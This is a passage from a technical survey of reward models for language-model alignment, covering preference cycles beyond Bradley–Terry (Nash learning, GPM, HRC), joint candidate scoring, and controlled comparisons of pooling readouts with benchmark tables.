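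Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each log-odds value is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so the three sum to about 2.54. Bradley–Terry score differences around a cycle must sum to zero, so no scores fit exactly. If the training data contain the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model that predicts the correct 70%, and more data can't close the gap. A policy trained on these scores gets the same reward for all three responses, as if people had no preference among them.

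*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when Bradley–Terry scores can't match the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores also depend on the distribution of responses that annotators compare. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that distribution. In the 70% cycle, if A and B each make up 45% of the sampled responses and C makes up 10%, the average win rates are 57% for A, 50% for C and 43% for B. The fit therefore ranks A first, although C beats A 70% of the time. Training a policy changes which responses are common, so retraining the reward model on new comparisons could reorder the responses even if preferences stayed the same.

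### Losses that come from the Bradley–Terry link

Some preferences fail the test without containing a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, again each 70% of the time. The order is consistent, but the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so a Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two rates must predict that A beats C about 84% of the time. With equal data on each pair, the best fit predicts about 64% for A over B and B over C, and 76% for A over C. One score per response is enough here if a different rule turns scores into probabilities, such as one that gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of winning.

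The compromise can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A beats B about 60% of the time, A beats C about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but with equal data on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score. Xing interprets the percentages as a sign that people notice some differences more easily than others. In this interpretation, A is better than B and much better than C, but both differences are hard to see, while B's advantage over C is obvious.

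### How consistent annotators produce a cycle

A cycle doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three annotators who each have a complete ranking:

| Annotator | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox. A separate reward model for each annotator could represent that person's ranking, but one reward model for the pooled votes can't represent all three majority preferences.

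Munos and colleagues use examples like this to argue for replacing the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. A preference model can represent any pattern in its training data, including cycles. Training the policy then needs a new objective, since there is no score to maximize. In Nash learning, the objective is a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. For the three annotators above, that policy produces A, B and C each a third of the time.

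This also changes how a policy handles disagreement. In another of their examples, three types of annotator are almost equally common. The policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward gives only one response, and it switches entirely to another when one type's share of the population crosses one third. The Nash policy keeps mixing all three responses, in proportions that shift gradually as the shares change.

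Maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when Bradley–Terry scores fit perfectly. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint requires the policy to give the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing only the first two gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third response beats the mixture 50 times in 99. A more expressive reward model wouldn't remove the difference here, because it comes from averaging scores instead of counting wins.

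Munos and colleagues also trained summarization policies and had Google's PaLM 2 Large model compare them. The best Nash policy beat a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. They caution that the two methods used different learned models, so the experiment doesn't establish that either is better.

### The General Preference Model

A preference model that reads pairs is expensive. Comparing eight responses takes 28 passes through the network, or 56 with both orders, while a reward model needs eight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep the eight passes but replace each response's score with a vector. Their General Preference Model (GPM) works in three steps:

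1. The backbone reads the prompt and one response. A small head maps the final hidden state to a vector with an even number of entries, and the model rescales the vector to length 1.
2. A gate, which depends only on the prompt, sets a weight for each pair of entries.
3. To compare responses i and j, the model takes each pair of entries (a, b) and computes aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. The weighted sum of these terms, times a fixed constant, gives the log-odds.

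Swapping i and j reverses the sign of every term, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of the two possible outcomes therefore sum to one, and the order of the candidates can't affect which one is preferred.

With only two entries, each response is a point on a circle. If the weight and the constant are both 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120°, and sin 120° ≈ 0.866. Since σ(0.866) ≈ 0.70, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. This is the cycle that Bradley–Terry scores turned into a three-way tie.

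Without the rule that vectors have length 1, the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If each response i has the vector (rᵢ, 1), the formula gives rᵢ · 1 − 1 · rⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ. Zhang and colleagues proved that vectors with 2k entries can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among k responses. A model that processes each response separately can therefore represent cycles if it produces more than one number per response.

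To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets of cycles and trained both kinds of model on Google's Gemma 2B. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while the Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response one score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The team made the cycles from ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. The test confirms that a GPM can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people often have such preferences.

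On the RewardBench benchmark, the GPM averaged 82.29% with Gemma 2B, compared with 74.85% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 91.90% and 90.56%. Each GPM result is the best of four vector sizes. The GPM's ability to represent cycles can't explain these gains, because RewardBench compares one chosen response with one rejected response, and a single score can order any two responses correctly. The vectors, the gate or some other training detail must have made the right order easier to learn.

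The advantage mostly disappeared in a later test. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained GPMs and Bradley–Terry models on the same two backbones and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. With Gemma, GPMs of two sizes scored 55.32% and 56.40%, while Bradley–Terry scored 55.93%. With Llama, the GPMs scored 70.08% and 69.69%, while Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%.

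Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each kind of model, using SPPO, which trains on win probabilities, and GPO, which trains on log-odds. After three rounds, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' responses with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that also reports a win rate adjusted for length.

| Size of preference model, algorithm | Win rate: Bradley–Terry / GPM | Length-controlled win rate: Bradley–Terry / GPM | Average length: Bradley–Terry / GPM |
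|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

In all four cases, the GPM policies had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. Their responses were 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but length bias is the more likely explanation, given the length-controlled results.

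### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A GPM with small vectors can't represent every set of preferences either. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three. On the circle, D beats only the responses within the 180° ahead of it. No half-circle contains three points spaced 120° apart, so D can't beat all three. Huang and colleagues proved that representing a cycle with an overall winner takes vectors with at least four entries. They also proved that for any fixed vector size, there is some cycle that the GPM can't represent together with an overall winner.

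Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary score back in:

log-odds of i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the GPM's term. If cᵢⱼ always lies between −1 and 1, giving D a lead of 3 in r makes it win at least 88% of the time against each of the others, and the cycle among them survives. The trained model limits r to a fixed range and lets the gate scale the cyclic term, so the guarantee holds only if that range is wide enough.

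On synthetic data with a winner and a three-way cycle, HRC learned faster and ended up more accurate than a GPM with four entries, while a GPM with two entries failed to learn the cycle. On RewardBench 2, the best HRC model averaged 57.63% with Gemma and 70.95% with Llama, 1.70 and 0.85 points above Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues emphasize the benchmark's Ties section, where several answers are equally correct. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% there and Bradley–Terry 73.53%, a difference of one prompt (76 versus 75 correct out of 102).

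HRC also doesn't fully separate the two parts unless the vectors average to zero, and in one trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Comparing each response's vector with a nonzero average gives that response a fixed number, which works like a second ordinary score inside the cyclic part. The size of the cyclic part therefore doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

The best policies came from combining HRC with a training schedule that changes the weights of the two parts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the policy trained this way with the Gemma-based model won 46.8% of comparisons. Policies trained with SPPO won 42.1% using the GPM and 40.9% using Bradley–Terry. The improvement is weak evidence that modeling cycles helps a policy, because the schedule gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, against 1.58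 for the ordinary score.

### Disagreement and context

Some distinctions are missing from the pairwise data itself. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent and chose at random. A preference model that reads both responses predicts 50% in both cases, so the limitation comes from the data rather than the scalar score.

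Asking each annotator to rank all three responses would tell the two populations apart. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a more general result from other researchers that pairwise choices alone can't identify different types of annotator. If the labels record which group each annotator belongs to, a reward model can have a separate head for each group.

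A third possible cause of an even split, Xing points out, is that the difference between the two responses is large but hard to notice. If few annotators spot a subtle error in a fluent answer, that answer may be chosen about as often as the correct one, and the reward model learns nearly equal scores for the two. Collecting more votes under the same conditions makes the estimate of the split more precise but doesn't reveal the error.

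Preferences can also depend on which other responses are shown. Suppose people prefer A to B when shown only those two, but prefer B to A when C is shown as well. A fixed score can't represent this, because r(A) > r(B) would have to be true in one case and false in the other. A GPM can't either, since its log-odds for A and B don't depend on C.

A milder version of the problem comes from the link, the function that turns scores into choice probabilities. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several responses gives each one a share of choices proportional to e^r, where r is its score. If people choose A and B equally often when comparing the two, A and B get equal scores and therefore equal shares in any larger set. But if C is a near copy of A, people might choose B half the time and split the other half between A and C. A link that also took similarity between responses into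 account could predict this from the same scores.

| Preferences | One score per response, any link | Bradley–Terry | GPM with enough entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| A beats B, B beats C, A beats C, all at 70% | Possible | Right order, wrong percentages | Possible |
| Xing's example with 60%, 60% and 88% | Possible | Can reverse A and B | Possible |
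| A and B change places when C appears | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Opposed groups rather than indifference | Indistinguishable | Indistinguishable | Indistinguishable |

### Scoring all candidates in one pass

A response's score can depend on the other candidates only if the network reads them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, put the prompt and all the candidate responses into one sequence, with a separator token between responses, and read a score at the last token of each response. They trained the model to give the best response the highest score, using the cross-entropy loss −log[exp(r_best)/(exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))]. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

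Because of causal attention, each score can depend only on its own response and the ones before it. With two candidates, the scores can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences because the second score can depend on both responses. The scores from any single pass form a ranking, so a cycle can appear only across passes, when the model scores A with B, B with C, and C with A separately.

To limit bias from candidate order, Yang and colleagues shuffled the candidates during training. This discourages the model from favoring one position in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will judge a particular pair the same way in both orders. Zhang and colleagues report that models that read two responses together remain "highly asymmetric" even after shuffling. Averaging the score difference over both orders would remove the asymmetry but double the computation, and four candidates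 have 24 possible orders.

Yang and colleagues compared joint and separate scoring on two 4-billion-parameter vision-language models, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, using about 73,000 training examples. The model picks the best of four responses in the last two tests in the table and compares pairs in the others.

| Test | Molmo2: joint / separate | Qwen3-VL: joint / separate |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1% / 57.7% | 63.6% / 67.4% |
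| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8% / 61.9% | 71.2% / 73.5% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 88.8% / 64.7% | 84.7% / 88.8% |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3% / 60.8% | 64.9% / 58.1% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 52.5% / 41.2% | 58.8% / 49.6% |
| MR²Bench-Video | 47.1% / 37.6% | 47.5% / 40.6% |
| Average | 64.8% / 54.0% | 65.1% / 63.0% |

Joint scoring won every test on Molmo2, but on Qwen3-VL separate scoring won all three pairwise image tests. The largest gap, 24 points, is on MM-RLHF RewardBench, a pairwise test where one score per response is in principle enough to get every answer right. So that gap reflects how easily each model learned, and it varies greatly with the backbone.

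The joint and separate models also differ in their training loss. The joint models used cross-entropy over all the candidates, and the separate models used the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss. These losses differ whenever an example has more than two responses, as 35.1% of examples in the full training set do. Applying cross-entropy to separately computed scores would isolate the effect of joint reading. Within joint scoring, a loss based on the full ranking lowered the Molmo2 average from 64.8% to 63.8%, so the choice of loss can affect accuracy by at least a point.

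Yang and colleagues used both joint and separate reward models to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With groups of four and joint scoring, the policy's win rate on WildVision, an open-ended test, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With separate scoring it reached 55.8%, even though the team reported the best of several configurations. On LLaVA-Bench the score rose from 92.4 to 97.0 with joint scoring and fell to 91.6 with separate scoring. On MMHal it rose from 3.98 to 4.25 with joint scoring and to 4.17 with separate scoring.

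Yang and colleagues credit the direct comparison of candidates. A difference in accuracy would explain the result equally well, since separate scoring was also about 11 points less accurate on Molmo2 in the benchmark tests. They also point out that the joint model's reward rose steadily during training while the separate model's stayed flat, but these rewards are each model's own scores, which can rise without any improvement in quality.

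Joint scoring also cut the time per example by a factor of up to 3.9 for four responses about a video, because the network processes the video only once.

### How often cycles occur

Skeptics can object that most cycles in preference data are noise, so a model that represents them gains little. Noise does produce cycles easily. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each pair gets one vote, which is independently correct with probability p. The three votes form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), or 21% when p is 0.7.

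Yang and colleagues' video benchmark has roughly this many votes per pair. They collected about 94,000 judgments on 19 models' answers to 497 questions, which form about 85,000 possible pairs. The combined judgments formed a graph with 57,998 edges, each pointing from a preferred response to a less preferred one. They then deleted edges until no cycles remained, leaving 45,036. The deleted 22% may be noise, real disagreement or a mixture. Since the finished benchmark has no cycles, representing them can't improve a model's score.

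Liu, Long and colleagues proved that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version, each annotator picks a ranking at random, so the annotators share no sense of quality. A second version makes some responses more popular than others but limits how large the differences can be. Even with random rankings, three annotators who rank three responses produce a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. The probability approaches 1 because one cyclic triple is enough and large sets contain many triples (161,700 for 100 responses). Cycles should be less likely in a best-of-4 choice, which involves only four triples, and among real annotators, who agree more than random ones do.

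Xing measured cycles in 15,001 real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total by squared size. In simulated votes with no true cycles, the remainder averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations, so noise is unlikely to account for the whole remainder (p = 0.008). But the effect is small, because after a correction for noise, the best Bradley–Terry fit lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit.

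These cycles are also between models, which can form a cycle even when their responses don't. Munos and colleagues show this with three policies that each produce one of three numbers at random: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The higher number is always preferred, so one score per response describes every preference. Yet the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The Chatbot Arena votes could therefore contain real cycles even if a single score could rank the responses to every prompt. Testing for cycles between responses would take many votes on each of several pairs of responses to the same prompt.

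## Controlled comparisons of pooling methods on the same backbone

A backbone trained with the head can in principle compensate for almost any pooling rule. Measuring how well it does this requires ablations, which change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed. Several teams have compared pooling rules this way, and their results conflict.

### An early comparison on LLaMA-7B

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared four readouts on Meta's LLaMA-7B: mean pooling, max pooling, the hidden state at the last real token of the response, and the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token that follows it. They trained each version for one pass over about 91,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses.

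The last real token gave the highest test accuracy throughout training, and max pooling gave the lowest. The end-of-sequence token did clearly worse than the real token just before it, even though causal attention lets the end token's state draw on everything that the earlier state can. Cheng and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's pretraining never included the end token, and that fewer than 200,000 comparisons were too few for the backbone to learn to collect information at that token. If they are right, last-token pooling works well only at a token that pretraining has already made informative.

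The team plotted accuracy curves without final numbers, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell the exact gaps between them. The team also found that the position of filler tokens, which bring all sequences in a training batch to the same length, could affect accuracy even though it is unrelated to the pooling method. Putting the filler on the left instead of the right barely changed accuracy on the helpful and harmless test sets, but clearly lowered it on two others.

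### Last-token and mean pooling on three backbones

Miao and colleagues made the fullest comparison, training last-token and mean-pooled baselines for their AdaJudge model. They used Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as backbones. They trained on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, using LoRA, which leaves a backbone's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Both baselines had the same kind of head, with a hidden layer.

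| Backbone and readout | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mean | 79.4% | 55.3% | 29.4% | 54.7% | 55.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 93.6% | 74.3% | 35.0% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mean | 91.5% | 75.3% | 41.4% | 69.4% | 64.0% |
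| Qwen3-4B, AdaJudge | 91.9% | 76.7% | 43.7% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mean | 86.0% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% | 66.0% |

In overall RM-Bench accuracy, last-token pooling scored 3.3 points higher than mean pooling on Phi-3.5-mini, mean pooling scored 1.8 points higher on Qwen3-4B, and the two tied on Qwen3-8B. The biggest difference in the comparison was nevertheless on Qwen3-8B. Mean pooling scored 8.8 points higher there on Hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and 7.1 points lower on Easy, where the right answer does. It scored slightly lower on Normal, where both answers have the same style. So the mean-pooled model was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it rewarded elaborate style less.

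Qwen3-4B shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Phi-3.5-mini shows the opposite, with mean pooling losing 5.3 points on Hard and gaining almost nothing on Easy. Mean pooling therefore doesn't reduce style bias in general. With about 1,300 prompts, the choice of test prompts probably shifts a Hard score by at most about three points, which is less than any of the three gaps. The gaps could still come from random variation in training, since each score comes from one trained model.

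On JudgeBench, mean pooling scored higher on all three backbones, but only by two, six and one of the 350 pairs. Miao and colleagues cite the two-pair difference on Phi as a sign that last-token pooling performs poorly on holistic judgments.

They explain the mixed results by arguing that each rule suits a different task. Last-token pooling should do better in mathematics, where a specific error or the final answer is decisive, and mean pooling should do better in safety, where evidence is spread through the response. In safety, mean pooling led by 5.0 and 2.7 points on the two Qwen models but trailed by 6.4 on Phi-3.5-mini. In mathematics, last-token pooling led by 4.4 points on Phi-3.5-mini and 0.6 on Qwen3-8B, but trailed by 0.4 on Qwen3-4B. Only Qwen3-8B fits both predictions, and its lead for last-token pooling in mathematics is very small.

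### How AdaJudge combines pooling rules

AdaJudge avoids choosing one rule by computing three and weighting them separately for each input:

1. A few small transformer layers on top of the backbone, called refinement blocks, process the hidden states again. There are three on the Qwen models and two on Phi-3.5-mini. A gate mixes the blocks' outputs, with weights that depend on the average hidden state of the input.
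2. The model computes three pooled vectors from the refined states: the last response token, the mean over response tokens, and an attention-weighted average over prompt and response. Each vector has its own head, which gives the scores s_L, s_M and s_A.
3. A router, another small network, takes these three vectors and the average state of the prompt. It returns three positive weights that sum to one.
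4. The reward is the weighted sum r = π_L·s_L + π_M·s_M + π_A·s_A.

During training, a penalty applies when the router puts too much weight on a single rule.

The trained Qwen3-4B model gave attention pooling more weight on mathematics and code, and mean pooling more weight on safety. It gave the last token relatively little weight everywhere. Miao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the last token's state is generally insufficient once the model has richer information from other tokens.

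However, the router's weights are hard to interpret because they depend on the response as well as the prompt. Suppose two responses to a prompt both have s_L = 0, s_M = 2 and s_A = 1. If the router weights these scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the first response, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for the second, the rewards are 1.2 and 0.8. They differ only because the weights differ. The heads' scores also have no fixed scale, so a rule with a small weight can still determine the result of many comparisons if its scores vary widely.

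AdaJudge had the best overall score on every backbone, but on Phi-3.5-mini the average is misleading. Compared with last-token pooling, AdaJudge raised the Easy score by 13.1 points and the Normal score by 5.8, but lowered the Hard score by 13.6 points, to 21.1%. The resulting model comes closer than any other in the table to always favoring the richer style. Training a policy against it would strongly reward added length and formatting, so it may well be a worse reward model for training than the last-token version, despite its higher average.

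Routing alone also seems to contribute little. Without the refinement blocks, the Qwen3-4B version with the router scored 69.8% on RM-Bench, 0.4 points above plain mean pooling, and 62.6% on JudgeBench, 1.4 points below it. The full model's larger gains required both parts, and training it took about 8.1 hours instead of 5.3.

### Adding layers changes which rule wins

Miao and colleagues also tested single pooling rules on top of the refinement blocks. This second comparison of last-token and mean pooling on Qwen3-4B gave different results.

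| Readout on Qwen3-4B | Safety, no refinement | Safety, refined | Mathematics, no refinement | Mathematics, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 80.8% | 84.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Mean | 85.8% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| Attention | Not tested | 81.4% | Not tested | 68.0% |
| Router over all three | 84.7% | 84.5% | 68.7% | 68.9% |

On safety, mean pooling went from leading the last token by 5.0 points to trailing it by 7.7. In mathematics, mean pooling was already slightly ahead, and its lead grew to 3.0 points. Miao and colleagues call the mathematics result an inversion because they had expected the last token to do better there. They suggest that refinement spreads local signals about the reasoning across all positions, where averaging can capture them. But this spreading should also have helped mean pooling on safety, where its accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

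Besides the refinement blocks, the comparison also changes which tokens are averaged. The unrefined baseline averages over the prompt and response, while AdaJudge's mean covers only the response. Refinement probably isn't the main cause of the improvement in mathematics, because the router reached 68.7% there without any refinement blocks, far above either plain baseline. In code, the plain baselines scored 67.6% and 68.0%, while the refined mean, refined attention pooling and both routed models all scored between 59.9% and 62.1%. A difference in readout or training between the two plain baselines and the other models would fit this pattern better than refinement does.

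As further evidence for refinement, the team measured how well the direction from the rejected response's pooled vector to the chosen one's aligned with the direction that raises the score. Refinement improved this alignment for mean and attention pooling, but not for the last token. However, this improvement would be expected because the heads had been trained on refined vectors. Better alignment also did not predict better accuracy on safety, where refinement raised accuracy for the last token and lowered it for mean pooling.

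### Pooling rules and heads on Molmo2-4B

Yang and colleagues found much smaller differences on Molmo2-4B, the vision-language model they used to score several candidates jointly. They trained every variant with LoRA on the same 73,000 examples for three epochs and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. The default used last-token pooling and a head with one hidden layer and SiLU activation.

| What changed | Variant | Average accuracy |
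|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Last token, SiLU head | 64.8% |
| Pooling | Mean over the response | 64.6% |
| Pooling | First and last token, joined into a longer vector | 63.4% |
| Pooling | First token plus last token | 63.3% |
| Pooling | First token minus last token | 62.7% |
| Head | Linear | 64.0% |
| Head | ReLU | 64.0% |
| Head | GeLU | 63.8% |
| Head | SeLU | 63.2% |
| Head | Tanh | 60.5% |

The 0.2-point gap between last-token and mean pooling is too small to show that either is better. Adding the first token, whose state can't reflect the rest of the response, lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points.

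Making the head more flexible improved accuracy only slightly. On Molmo2-4B's 2,560-dimensional vectors, a linear head has 2,561 parameters, while the default head, with 1,024 hidden units, has about 2.6 million and was 0.8 points more accurate. Yang and colleagues note that BaseReward, a paper on another multimodal reward model, also found a SiLU head best. But BaseReward chose its head by average score on the same benchmarks it used for the final evaluation, which favors whichever variant happened to do well on those tests.

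Scores on individual benchmarks varied much more than the average. The tanh head had the lowest average, yet it scored 69.1% on VL-RewardBench, seven points above the default. On MM-RLHF RewardBench it scored 73.5%, compared with 88.8% for the default. The SeLU head trailed the default by ten points on MR²Bench-Image, which has only 240 prompts, and beat it by 2.4 points on two other benchmarks. Since changing an activation function can shift scores this much, a difference of a few points between pooling rules on one benchmark is weak evidence that either rule is better.

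### Reading from a frozen backbone

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, so it shows what a readout can extract when the backbone can't adapt to it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether a response to a science question satisfies one stated criterion, such as explaining where the energy in a reaction comes from. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4o. The test set had 300 questions with two responses each, for a total of 4,518 decisions.

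The team reports macro-F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores. Each F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 50 | 0.767 |
| Linear, last token | 100 | 0.805 |
| Linear, last token | 1,000 | 0.834 |
| Linear, mean pooling | 1,000 | 0.761 |
| 32 hidden units, last token | 1,000 | 0.834 |
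| 64 hidden units, last token | 1,000 | 0.840 |
| Linear, last token averaged over four layers | 1,000 | 0.839 |

The last-token probe did slightly better with 50 training questions than the mean-pooled probe with 1,000. Changing the head or averaging over layers made almost no difference. The choice of layer mattered more. A last-token probe on the first layer scored 0.738, while probes on layers 16 to 23 scored between 0.833 and 0.841.

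The task gives the last token an advantage it wouldn't have in an ordinary reward model. Xie and colleagues describe the input as a question, a response and a criterion, in that order. If the prompt follows this order, the response's hidden states can't depend on the criterion, so a mean over the whole input mostly averages states computed without it. The model would also ordinarily begin its answer from the last token, so pretraining already encourages the backbone to gather the relevant information there.

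Pooling can also use more than one token without using the whole sequence. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses the hidden states of Qwen3-4B to predict the value of a policy's reasoning, meaning its expected reward. Averaging the states over the last 5, 10 or 15 tokens gave correlations of 0.822, 0.834 and 0.833 with the target. The window's exact width therefore mattered little in this range, though a value predictor may depend on different evidence than a preference model does.

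*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from such a window. Its reward model evaluates questions that peer reviewers might ask about a scientific paper. Experts labeled 572 question-paper pairs on three yes-or-no criteria: whether the question takes effort to answer, cites evidence from the paper, and is grounded in the paper's content. The team trained a separate head for each criterion on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and compared two kinds of head.

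| Head | Backbone | No pooling | Last 50 tokens | Last 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple head with a hidden layer | Frozen | 62% | 65% | Not reported |
| Simple head with a hidden layer | Trained | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Transformer head | Frozen | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Transformer head | Trained | 70% | 73% | 72% |

Pooling the last 50 tokens added three or four points, and the transformer head added six or seven. The transformer head splits the single pooled vector of 2,880 numbers into segments and applies attention to those segments, not to the tokens of the response, so its advantage must come from transforming the same vector more flexibly.

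That advantage is surprising, because flexible heads usually need more data and this dataset has only 572 pairs. Even with all of them in the test set, an accuracy of 70% on one criterion would have a 95% confidence interval of almost four points either way. The actual test split is smaller, so the pooling gains are uncertain. The gain from the transformer head is harder to dismiss, but Yang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found no comparable gain from simpler changes to the head.

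### Using the score to select responses

Best-of-N sampling tests a readout on a policy's own responses rather than on fixed pairs. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare two readouts, hidden states from the last token and hidden states averaged across tokens, on Llama 2 7B without any prior safety training. The reward model, trained on human safety preferences, has a linear classifier on each layer of the backbone and combines the classifiers' outputs using learned weights.

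The results are rates of unsafe output, so lower is better. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, labeled the selected responses on each set of prompts.

| Prompts and safety classifier | No selection | Last-token selection | Averaged-state selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team prompts, Llama Guard 2 | 32.5% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic red-team prompts, MD-Judge | 56.6% | 35.7% | 59.0% |
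| Do-Not-Answer, Llama Guard 2 | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Do-Not-Answer, MD-Judge | 22.2% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| Salad-Bench, Llama Guard 2 | 35.2% | 17.7% | 43.4% |
| Salad-Bench, MD-Judge | 68.3% | 43.4% | 77.3% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt, Llama Guard 2 | 16.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt, MD-Judge | 65.9% | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Last-token selection made the output safer in all eight rows. Selection with averaged states made it safer in five and less safe in three, including both Salad-Bench rows. Averaged states did slightly better than the last token on Do-Not-Answer under Llama Guard 2. Averaged over the eight rows, the unsafe rate fell from 41.1% to 25.4% with the last token, but only to 39.5% with averaged states.

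The two classifiers differ widely in how much output they flag as unsafe. Without selection, Llama Guard 2 flagged 16.4% of responses on Real-Toxic-Prompt, and MD-Judge flagged 65.9%. By both classifiers, the last token was better in seven of the eight rows, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing even if the absolute rates aren't.

Deng and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes in too much irrelevant information. Length is another possible explanation. In the examples they examined, unsafe responses tended to be longer and more complex than safe ones, so a readout that favored length would tend to select unsafe text. But they examined only a handful of examples and didn't measure the lengths of the responses that each readout selected, so we can't tell whether length was the cause.

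*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found the opposite with the same kind of selection. Its reward model chooses among sampled outputs for a particular user, and the ablation used LaMP-4, a test of writing news headlines in a given author's style. Replacing mean pooling with last-token pooling lowered the result to 12.46%, below the 13.58% from choosing at random. Sampling more candidates made the last-token result worse. For many prompts, the last-token model had apparently learned to score outputs contrary to the true preference.

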